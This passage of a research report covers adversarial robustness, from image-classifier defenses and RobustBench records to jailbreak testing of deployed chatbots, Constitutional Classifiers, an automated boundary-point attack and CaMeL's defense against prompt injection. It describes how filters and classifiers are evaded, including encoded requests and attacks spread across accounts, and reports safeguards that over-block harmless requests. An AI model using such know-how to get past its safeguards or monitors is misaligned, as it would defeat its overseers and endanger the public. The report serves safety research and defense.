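The factor d comes from an assumption called isoperimetry, which requires every smooth function to stay close to its average over most of the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption. Peter (2026) reports in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* that the bound then weakens to about √(n / P), so it no longer requires more parameters than fitting the data does. Developers may also be able to avoid the law by stopping training before the model starts to fit the noise.

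Theoretical work in 2026 has widened the law's scope. Peter proved versions for less tightly concentrated data, for mixtures of different kinds of data, for models with several outputs and for examples that depend on one another. He also describes a version for classifiers by von Berg and colleagues (2026), in which the average distance to the decision boundary is at most of order

p / (n√d),

where p is the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. To keep this distance constant, p has to grow in proportion to n√d, a smaller increase than the factor of d in the original law. These are minimum requirements, and a large model can still fail. Peter cites one simple type of model that stays vulnerable at any size.

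### Language models

A jailbreaker can write any prompt, so bounds on robustness to small input changes do not apply directly to language models. Theorists have instead studied what a filter or other protective layer can do.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) considers filters that check a model's prompts or answers without access to its internals. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it finds significant computational barriers to both kinds of filtering. For example, if the model can decode an encoded harmful request but the filter cannot, the filter has no way to tell the request from a harmless message in the same code.

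The filter could still reject anything it cannot read, though it would then block some harmless messages. The result concerns whether a filter can catch every harmful prompt, not how many it catches in practice or how much work it takes to get past one. It also assumes no access to the model's internals, so it doesn't rule out detectors that monitor internal activity, although attackers have defeated some of these too, including JBShield.

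*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) analyses wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Let D(x) be the rewritten version of prompt x, and let S be the set of safe prompts, those for which a measure of the model's misbehaviour is below some threshold. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged, so D(x) = x for every x in S.
- The wrapper is continuous, so a small change to the prompt never makes its output jump.
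- The space of prompts is connected, meaning that it does not split into separate pieces.

If a connected space of prompts contains some that are safe and some that are not, the set of safe prompts has a boundary. Misbehaviour on that boundary exactly equals the threshold, so prompts there are not safe. A continuous wrapper that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must also leave the boundary prompts unchanged, so at least one prompt that is not safe gets through unchanged.

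One borderline prompt may do little harm, but a whole region of prompts remains unsafe if misbehaviour also rises faster beyond the boundary than the wrapper can reduce it.

The theorem in *The Defense Trilemma* assumes continuity, which fits text poorly because text consists of separate words. The paper addresses this by showing that any finite set of observations fits into a continuous space, where the theorem applies. But the prompts that get through may then be points between real texts, which nobody could type. The theorem also does not cover systems that can reject a prompt instead of rewriting it. Many filters reject prompts, and the software checks that held up in recent re-tests likewise block forbidden outputs or actions.

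### Which kind of intractability?

None of these theorems shows that robustness is impossible for photographs or language models, though two would support that claim if their assumptions held. If images filled the cube evenly, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues would imply that almost all of them are vulnerable to attack. If photographs resembled the task of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, gradient descent could not learn a useful robust classifier in any reasonable time. But adversarial training has produced some lasting robustness on CIFAR-10, so neither theorem can fully describe those photographs.

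The claim that perfect robustness is impossible has more support, though each result is conditional. Gilmer and colleagues' theorem implies it for any classifier that still makes mistakes on the spheres, and Tsipras and colleagues' theorem implies it for any highly accurate classifier on their overlapping classes. Daniely's proof supports it only for networks with random weights. The results on filters and wrappers support it for those types of defense, but not for every system that contains a language model.

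The most direct evidence on the claim that **extra money buys little robustness** comes from Schmidt and colleagues and from Bubeck and Sellke. In their settings, robustness takes many more examples or parameters than accuracy alone, but the increase is polynomial, so a well-funded developer might be able to afford it. The sphere theorem suggests worse returns, since a ten-thousandfold reduction in errors only doubles the distance to the nearest mistake. The hardness theorems suggest the worst returns, because the computation grows exponentially, but only for tasks that resemble the ones constructed in the proofs. The return on real images depends on how concentrated they are and how many dimensions they effectively have, and nobody knows either with any precision.

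## Which image-classifier defenses survived, and how much protection do they give?

Adversarial training is the main exception to the record of broken image-classifier defenses. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* says that all defenses without a proof of robustness end up broken unless they are based on adversarial training. Since 2020, RobustBench has ranked classifiers under the same strong attack, AutoAttack, so its rankings show fairly reliably whether defenses have improved.

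### Training against an attacker

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the training as a contest between an attacker and a network:

min_θ E[ max_{|δ_i| ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, L is its loss on photograph x with correct label y, and E is the average over all photographs. The attacker chooses the change δ, within the limit, that maximizes the loss. Training then adjusts the parameters to minimize this worst-case loss.

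For CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, the training loop is as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled photographs and change each one at random within the limit.
2. Attack each photograph with seven steps of projected gradient descent, moving every colour value by 2 at each step.
3. Adjust the network's parameters to lower its loss on the altered photographs, using the original labels.
4. Take the next batch and compute new attacks, since the network has changed.

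Step 3 treats the altered photographs as fixed, even though changing the parameters also changes the best attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions when the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

The network also has to be large enough. Small networks trained against the multi-step attack learned to give every image the same label. On CIFAR-10, a standard network with its layers made ten times wider and trained this way classified 87.3% of untouched photographs correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, it classified 95.2% of untouched photographs correctly.

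### Why the claim held

Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to attack the network. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below the claimed figure. In late 2020 RobustBench listed the method at 44.04% accuracy under attack, 1.8 points below the original claim, and the figure was the same in April 2026. The comparison is slightly inexact because the listed network has 87.14% accuracy on untouched photographs instead of 87.3% and may be a different trained copy.

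Adversarial training probably held up because the attack used in training was already close to the strongest possible gradient-based attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. It found many different adversarial examples, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. A later gradient-based attack was therefore unlikely to find a much more damaging example. Rare examples of that kind could still exist, but years of further attacks have not revealed many.

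The attack used in training also has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on the one-step fast gradient sign method, the networks learned to recognise the narrow range of changes it produces, but had no robustness against the multi-step attack. Adversarial training also produces an ordinary network with usable gradients, whereas many of the broken defenses added a component that made the gradients unusable.

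Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" at a time when other designers were reporting much higher figures. Nineteen later methods rank below their method in the April 2026 list, although some were meant to reduce the computation needed for training or make networks smaller.

### Eight years of RobustBench

The table shows some of the main improvements in the best robust accuracy that RobustBench reports for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Generated images are pictures made by another model.

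| Year | Main change | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Original adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | New loss function | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network and extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

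From 2018 to 2024 the best result rose by 29.67 points, or about 4.9 points a year. Most of the gain came early:

- 2018 to 2020: 21.83 points in two years, or about 11 a year.
- 2020 to 2024: 7.84 points in four years, or about 2 a year.
- 2024 to April 2026: no gain.

The early rate looks faster than it was because the list dates the original method by its 2018 conference. Measured from the paper's first appearance in June 2017, the rate up to October 2020 was about 6.5 points a year, still clearly faster than the later rate.

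Much of the progress depended on more data. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) traced the record for networks trained without additional images, which rose from 44.04% to only 61.10%. The best network trained with generated images reached 71.07% the same year. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' theoretical result that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning.

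Accuracy on untouched photographs rose along with the later gains in robust accuracy, but robust classifiers still make more mistakes on these photographs than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinary ones. On untouched photographs, the robust classifiers were on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The second comparison better measures how much accuracy is lost by making a network robust, though Bunzel had to use a similar design rather than the same one for more than half of the networks. The ten most robust classifiers were 5.9 points below the best ordinary one.

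Robust networks lose more accuracy on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the average loss compared with similar networks was 17.5 points, or 14.0 when Bunzel counted only exact matches. The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench's list for that task was 42.66%, from a network that classified 75.22% of untouched photographs correctly.

### Additions that did not help

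Several designers tried to improve on adversarial training by adding a component to an adversarially trained network. These additions appeared to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but attacks adapted to them removed the gain. The table gives robust accuracy for four cases from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists. A neural ODE is a layer that processes its input as a continuous flow, and MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals.

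| Addition | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE (CIFAR-10) | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 network (CIFAR-10) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on the 2024 record network (CIFAR-10) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 network (CIFAR-100) | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All four were slightly worse than the network they were supposed to improve. The attacks on MeanSparse used the smooth stand-in for gradients that Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. Bunzel still names a MeanSparse network the most robust on CIFAR-10, based on the 75.28% figure, but RobustBench ranks it second because of the adapted attack.

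For plain adversarially trained networks, by contrast, heavier attacks have often lowered measured accuracy by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. The 2020 record fell from 65.88% to 65.87%, and a newer attack lowered the CIFAR-100 record from 42.67% to 42.66%. The long-term trend is therefore more credible than the figures designers reported for most broken defenses, although every number in it is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

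### How far can scale go?

The 2024 record comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether CIFAR-10 was still unsolved because nobody had used enough computation. To find out, they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results, including

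L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′.

L is the loss, which combines performance with and without an attack. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The other symbols are fitted constants, and B′ and E′ depend on how realistic the generated images are. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E′ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data.

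The formulas indicated that an earlier record network from 2023 was too large for the amount of data it had seen. With the same training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large on more data, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. They then used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train a larger network, which reached 73.71%. Part of that computation goes to the attacks, since ten attack steps make each round of training take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

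Bartoldson and colleagues project that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with perfect generated images. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. Increasing computation from 10²¹ to 10³⁰ operations would add about 16 points, or less than 2 points on average for each tenfold increase. The projection extends far beyond the experiments and assumes that training methods stay the same. Better algorithms could change it, and Bartoldson and colleagues argue that progress now depends on them.

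To see why the curve levels off, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three team members and GPT-4 the 2,629 altered photographs that the team's best network got wrong. If people correctly labeled every photograph that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the projected ceiling. The team judged 727 of the photographs invalid because the attack had left no clear picture of the original object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

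This weakens the assumption that a change of 8/255 always preserves the correct label. Attacks on an undefended network usually look like faint noise, but an attacker may have to make a horse look like something else to fool a robust network. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid photographs, their network's robust accuracy rose to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy rose to 96.46%, which still leaves a gap of about 17 points. The human figure is rough because only three people took part, all from the research team, and the attacks weren't designed to fool people.

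### Since 2024

No CIFAR-10 network had overtaken the 2024 record by April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), published in June, still ranks the 2024 network first. But RobustBench's April list contains no entries dated later than 2024. Researchers may have stopped improving the result, or lost interest in the benchmark and stopped submitting to it. The projected cost of further gains would be a reason for either.

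Some recent work aims to reduce the computation needed for robustness. Fast adversarial training uses a much shorter attack, but it can suddenly fail during training, leaving a network that resists little besides that attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a fast method that had failed in half its runs. The modified method did not fail in any of four runs, and its average robust accuracy with a small standard network was 50.45% under AutoAttack. That is only 0.46 points better than the strongest earlier fast method, but 6 points above the original 2018 result. A slower multi-step method still did better, but it required several times as much computation.

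### What the protection is worth

The record network labels 93.68% of untouched photographs correctly and 73.71% under attack, so an attacker succeeds on about 21% of the photographs the network would otherwise get right. An undefended network in the same list labels none correctly under attack. This protection, together with the durability of the original method, refutes the claim that no defense makes a lasting difference to an attacker who adapts.

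This protection does little against an attacker who needs to succeed only once. If an attack on a randomly chosen photograph has a 21% chance of success, an attacker with five photographs has about a 70% chance of fooling the network with at least one. A white-box attacker can find out which one works before using it. The network would be more useful against an attacker who cannot choose which photographs to attack.

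The protection also weakens as the limit on the attacker's changes to the image grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a standard design trained against a ten-step attack had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at the smallest limit tested. At three successively larger limits, accuracy fell to 33.30%, 22.29% and 11.48%. Similarly, Mądry and colleagues had found that their MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just beyond the limit used in training.

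Attackers can also use a kind of change the designer did not train for. A network trained against small changes to every value may do badly when the limit applies to the total distance instead, because the attacker can concentrate a large change on a few pixels. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 networks under several such measures and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points. The exact figure deserves some caution, because the paper's reference table gives one network a robust accuracy of 64.58%, while RobustBench gives 60.73% for the network with the same design and ordinary accuracy. Still, a designer cannot assume that robustness to one kind of change carries over to another.

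### Defenses with a proof

A certified defense provides a floor that no future attack can lower, as long as the attacker stays within the stated limit. The main method for large networks is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest possible general guarantee. The method takes any classifier f, runs it on many copies of an image with different random noise, and outputs the most common answer:

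g(x) = arg max_c P(f(x + noise) = c).

The noise in each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose that f gives the most common class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then no change whose straight-line length is less than R can alter the answer, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Take σ = 0.5, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and suppose that 90% of the noisy copies are labelled "cat", so that p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28,

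R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The proof is based on the classifier that would be easiest to attack, given these probabilities. With two classes, that classifier separates them with a flat boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the "cat" side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 0.64. Moving the image that far straight towards the boundary leaves half the copies on each side, which ties the vote. Any shorter move leaves "cat" with a majority. Because the proof covers every change within the radius, this defense holds even if the attacker averages over the noise, unlike the random defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018.

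A radius of 0.64 is small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, it allows a change of only about 3/255 in each. Covering every change within the usual limit of 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74, and with σ = 0.5 the classifier would have to give more than 99.97% of the noisy copies the same label. More noise increases the radius at the same percentage but also makes the photographs harder to recognise.

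On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of photographs at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier that was right on 67% of unaltered ones. Certified accuracy fell to 37% at a radius of 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, with accuracy on unaltered photographs of 57% and 44%. These were the first large-scale results of this strength, and later work has improved on them. The guarantees also cover a narrow range of changes. If an attacker changes every value of a 224 × 224 colour photograph equally, a radius of 0.5 lets each value change by only about a third of one step out of 255.

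Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong and took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 photograph or 110 seconds for an ImageNet one. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies. The system declines to answer when the vote is too close, so an attacker can prevent an answer by pushing an image towards a tie. The guarantee protects less against this than against a wrong answer.

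Other certified methods prove robustness to small changes in every pixel value, the limit that RobustBench uses. RobustBench lists one from 2020, a five-layer network proven robust on 32.24% of CIFAR-10 photographs. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. RobustBench lists no proven minimum for the record network, which scored 73.71%. But the certified network correctly classifies only 44.73% of unaltered photographs, less than half the record network's accuracy on them.

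## Are deployed language-model safeguards getting harder to break?

People have broken almost every safeguard on commercial chatbots, so the number of breaks is a poor measure of progress. The difficulty of breaking a safeguard is more informative. Attackers with serious aims usually need a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, because making a weapon or breaking into a network raises dozens of questions. Researchers measure the difficulty of finding a universal jailbreak in expert hours or dollars.

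### From ten minutes to seven hours

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attack safeguards, often in cooperation with the developer. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, they had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The forbidden answers they obtained were about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

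Breaking the safeguards had become harder, however. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that got one leading system to comply with requests about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, the same result required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

Two systems are not enough to establish a trend. The institute did not name them or say whether the same company made both. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's tests, Davies said that one developer's latest model took about 30 minutes to break and another's took about five hours, so a change of developer could explain a tenfold difference. The topic of the request mattered even more. On a single model, his team needed about five hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse and about 10 minutes to break those against other harmful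 requests. Models whose parameters anyone can download are also much easier to break, since a user can remove the safeguards.

The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). Davies attributes the large gains to developers' deliberate investment in extra training and in separate classifiers that monitor conversations. The institute adds that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it understands messages that a weaker monitoring model does not. The 2025 impossibility result on filters describes the same weakness.

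The time experts need to break a safeguard also depends on how good their attacks are. Davies said his team developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, so a safeguard that takes seven hours to break today may be stronger than one that took seven hours two years ago. But he thought defenders were a long way from stopping dedicated attackers.

In May 2026 The Decoder reported the institute's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. Six hours is slightly less than the earlier seven, but that figure was for biology, the most heavily defended topic. If jailbreaks on other topics had typically taken minutes, as on the model Davies described, strong protection had spread to at least one more topic. OpenAI then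 updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

### Fifteen hundred attacks on each model

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, estimates the cost of a jailbreak in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The group's software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500. In July 2026 FAR.AI published results for the flagship models of four companies.

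The requests covered five topics: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Each attack was first tested on eight requests per topic. If it worked on at least half of them, it was tested on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, it was tested on the full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set for one topic.

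| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated minimum $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated minimum $14,200 |

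The $14,200 is a statistical estimate, not a sum that FAR.AI spent before giving up. It rests on a rule about repeated failure. If each random attack has probability p of being a universal jailbreak, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n.

After 1,000 failures, we can be 95% confident that p, the share of combinations that work, is at most about 0.3%. FAR.AI uses this kind of limit to estimate the minimum an attacker would probably have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists among the combinations. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so a rate of 0.3% would still allow for 300,000 that work.

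For the weaker models, FAR.AI also estimated what an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak would pay:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before a success × attempts per combination.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an attempt costs 2 cents and one combination in 50 works. Screening 50 combinations on eight requests each costs $8. If three pass and the attacker tests each on another 100 requests, that adds $6, for a total of $14. Testing all 50 on 100 requests each without screening would cost $100.

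The estimated cost of breaking a safeguard depends on the attacker's procedure as well as the safeguard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost for Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards at $24, based on the average spent per jailbreak found. Timm and colleagues put it at $206 for an attacker who screens first and $954 for one who does not. The highest figure is about 40 times the lowest, for the same model and topic. All three assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The ranking is more reliable than the amounts because it stayed the same under every method of calculation.

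FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, although according to the announcement, $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The biology result fits the institute's finding that biology is unusually well defended, but the automatic scoring may have missed some jailbreaks. When checked against human judgments, it missed a third of the harmful biology answers, so an attack that worked on every biology request might have scored only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses cannot have affected all attacks equally, because the scoring also missed 27% of harmful answers about explosives, where FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks. Even so, the lack of universal biology jailbreaks is weaker evidence of strong defenses than it would have been with a more sensitive test.

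Newer versions of a model are not always harder to break. Ten of the expert-chosen attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable on the other four topics.

A security company's index matches FAR.AI's findings at the extremes. F5 Labs (2026) reported in August that Fable 5 had entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. In an edition with newer models, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 High third. If the index is reliable, a developer can move from the bottom to near the top within months, which would support FAR.AI's claim that the weak models lacked only defenses that competitors already used. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing internal and external testing that OpenAI itself organised.

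### Passing a public test and failing an expert

GPT-5.5 also passed FAR.AI's test. In the week of 29 June 2026, none of the 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak, although the UK institute's experts had already found one in six hours. OpenAI had updated the safeguards after the institute's attack, so the two teams may have tested different versions, but both results could be correct even if they tested the same one.

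FAR.AI fixed all its attacks in advance, including the 500 that an expert had chosen, and adapted none of them to a particular model. Developers can read the same papers and forums as FAR.AI and train their safeguards on the techniques they find there. An attacker who adapts to a chatbot can use its responses to see which changes bring success closer. Similarly, a skilled person can open a lock with six ten-digit dials in at most 60 tries if each dial clicks at the right digit, while 1,500 random guesses at its million combinations have only about a 0.15% chance of success.

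Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive. They say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore come from a static test, the kind that also made the twelve research defenses look stronger than they were before Nasr and colleagues attacked them. The zeros still distinguish these models from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed the same test many times.

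Some models refuse harmful requests when asked directly but fail against known attacks. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, put harmful requests directly to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with publicly available parameters, and it refused them all. They then tried three attacks, which took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of an attacker's time and succeeded on 100%, 99.6% and 99.6% of requests. The quickest was a jailbreak published for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. DeepSeek can improve its next release, but it can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

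### Has anyone broken Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, outside firms, the US government and the UK institute had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak of the cyber protections. If so, Fable 5 was an exception to the institute's record of finding one in every system. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually.

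Two reports of jailbreaks appeared within days. The Japanese technology site @IT reported in *Claude Fable 5が早速脱獄される ある研究者が検証結果を公開* (2026) that a pseudonymous researcher claimed to have obtained restricted information about cyberattacks and other dangerous subjects. Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence of anyone getting past its strongest safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. The press account gives no success rate on a fixed set of requests, so it does not establish that the researcher had a universal jailbreak.

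The other report came from researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could do the same things. It calls this jailbreak minor because the jailbreak unlocked only a task that the safeguards had blocked as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak would unlock one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of them.

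Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but the distinction is useful because one borderline answer does not give a person the help needed for a serious attack. By this standard, neither report showed that Fable 5's main protection had failed, though they showed that determined people could get some blocked answers soon after release.

In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards and set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A new classifier now stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 two weeks after this change, so its result applies to the stricter version.

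### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's safeguards developed from a system that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Its constitution is a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. The list might allow questions about how vaccines work, for example, but forbid instructions for making a virus more dangerous. The system then works as follows:

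1. A language model writes a large number of example requests and answers for each category, both allowed and forbidden.
2. Software rewrites the examples in other languages and styles, including those of known jailbreaks.
3. Developers train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers.
4. When someone uses the chatbot, the first classifier checks the request. The second checks the answer as the model writes it, and can stop it partway through.

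The developers can respond to a new threat by changing the list, generating new examples and retraining the classifiers, without retraining the chatbot itself.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single jailbreak to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions. None of the 183 participants succeeded in an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts. But this prototype refused too many harmless requests and required too much computation. An improved version reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It increased the model's refusal rate on ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and its computation by 23.7%.

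In a public demonstration of the improved version in February 2025, four of 339 participants passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The bounty result therefore did not carry over to a version practical enough for Anthropic to deploy. Still, participants found only one universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,700 hours of attempts over about a week, whereas an expert in the UK institute's comparison had needed ten minutes to break the earlier system. The two measurements aren't directly comparable, because most participants in an open contest are less skilled than the institute's staff.

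The UK institute and its American counterpart later tested several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic changed the design in response, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described the next generation in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The earlier output classifier judged an answer without seeing the question, and could miss an answer that was harmful only in context. The new classifier reads both together. Because this takes more computation, a cheaper check examines all the traffic first and passes only suspicious conversations on. If the first check costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and a share q of the traffic goes on to the second, the average cost is

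c₁ + q · c₂.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the first check adds 0.2% to the computation needed for an answer, the second adds 40%, and 2% of conversations need both. The average increase is then 0.2% + 0.02 × 40% = 1%, a fortieth of the increase from running the second check on every conversation. A false alarm from the first check only wastes some computation, so the developers can make that check sensitive without refusing more harmless requests.

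The first check can be very cheap because it reuses the chatbot's own internal activity. If h is a list of numbers describing that activity, a linear probe computes

s = w · h + b,

where developers learn the weights w and the constant b from examples, and a high score s suggests harmful content. The complete system used one-fortieth of the computation that the new classifier would have needed by itself, and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues reported strong protection against universal jailbreaks after more than 1,700 hours of attacks. This generation therefore improved on the two costs that had made the prototype impractical.

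Months without a universal jailbreak do not prove that a safeguard is robust. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., February 2026) reported that a fully automated attack could find universal jailbreaks for Constitutional Classifiers without access to their internals, whereas earlier successful attacks had depended on people. FAR.AI's leaderboard excludes this type of attack, so its result for Fable 5 does not show whether the current classifiers would stop it.

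A practical weakness of the attack is that the safeguards flag many of its requests before it succeeds. A developer who looks only at single conversations may miss the jailbreak that finally works, but one who looks for accounts with many flagged requests could block the attacker first. Anthropic now keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days, partly to allow such investigations. The difficulty of breaking the safeguards can therefore depend on how many new accounts an attacker needs, which neither the institute's figure in hours nor FAR.AI's figure in dollars measures.

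### Limiting the damage outside the model

A classifier raises the number of attempts an attacker needs, but someone with enough time may still get through. Ordinary software around the model can make some outcomes impossible, however many times the attacker tries. CaMeL does this for prompt injection by dividing the work between two language models and a program that controls what they can do.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Maria the report mentioned in Tuesday's meeting notes. The first model receives only this request and writes a short plan in code to open the notes, find the report's name and Maria's address, and send her the report. The second model, which has no access to tools, extracts the name and address from the notes. A separate program carries out the plan and records where each piece of information came from.

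If an attacker has hidden an instruction in the notes to delete all files, nothing happens, because deleting files is not in the plan and the second model cannot delete anything. In symbols, if u is the user's request, d is the untrusted material and A(u, d) is the set of actions the system may take, then

A(u, d) ⊆ A(u) for every d,

where A(u) is the set of actions in the plan written from the request alone.

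The attacker might still trick the second model into returning the wrong address for Maria. The plan would then send the report to a stranger, so CaMeL also checks the information used in each action. A rule might allow the assistant to send a report only to people who already have access to it. The program tracks that the address came from untrusted notes, so it can block the message or ask the user to confirm it.

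These guarantees depend on the quality of the rules and the software that enforces them. If the rules allow the assistant to send a report to anyone in the company, an attacker can still have it sent to the wrong colleague. A user who approves every warning also removes much of the protection. And CaMeL can't guarantee that the second model reads a document correctly. Hidden text could make that model give the user a false summary without triggering any forbidden action.

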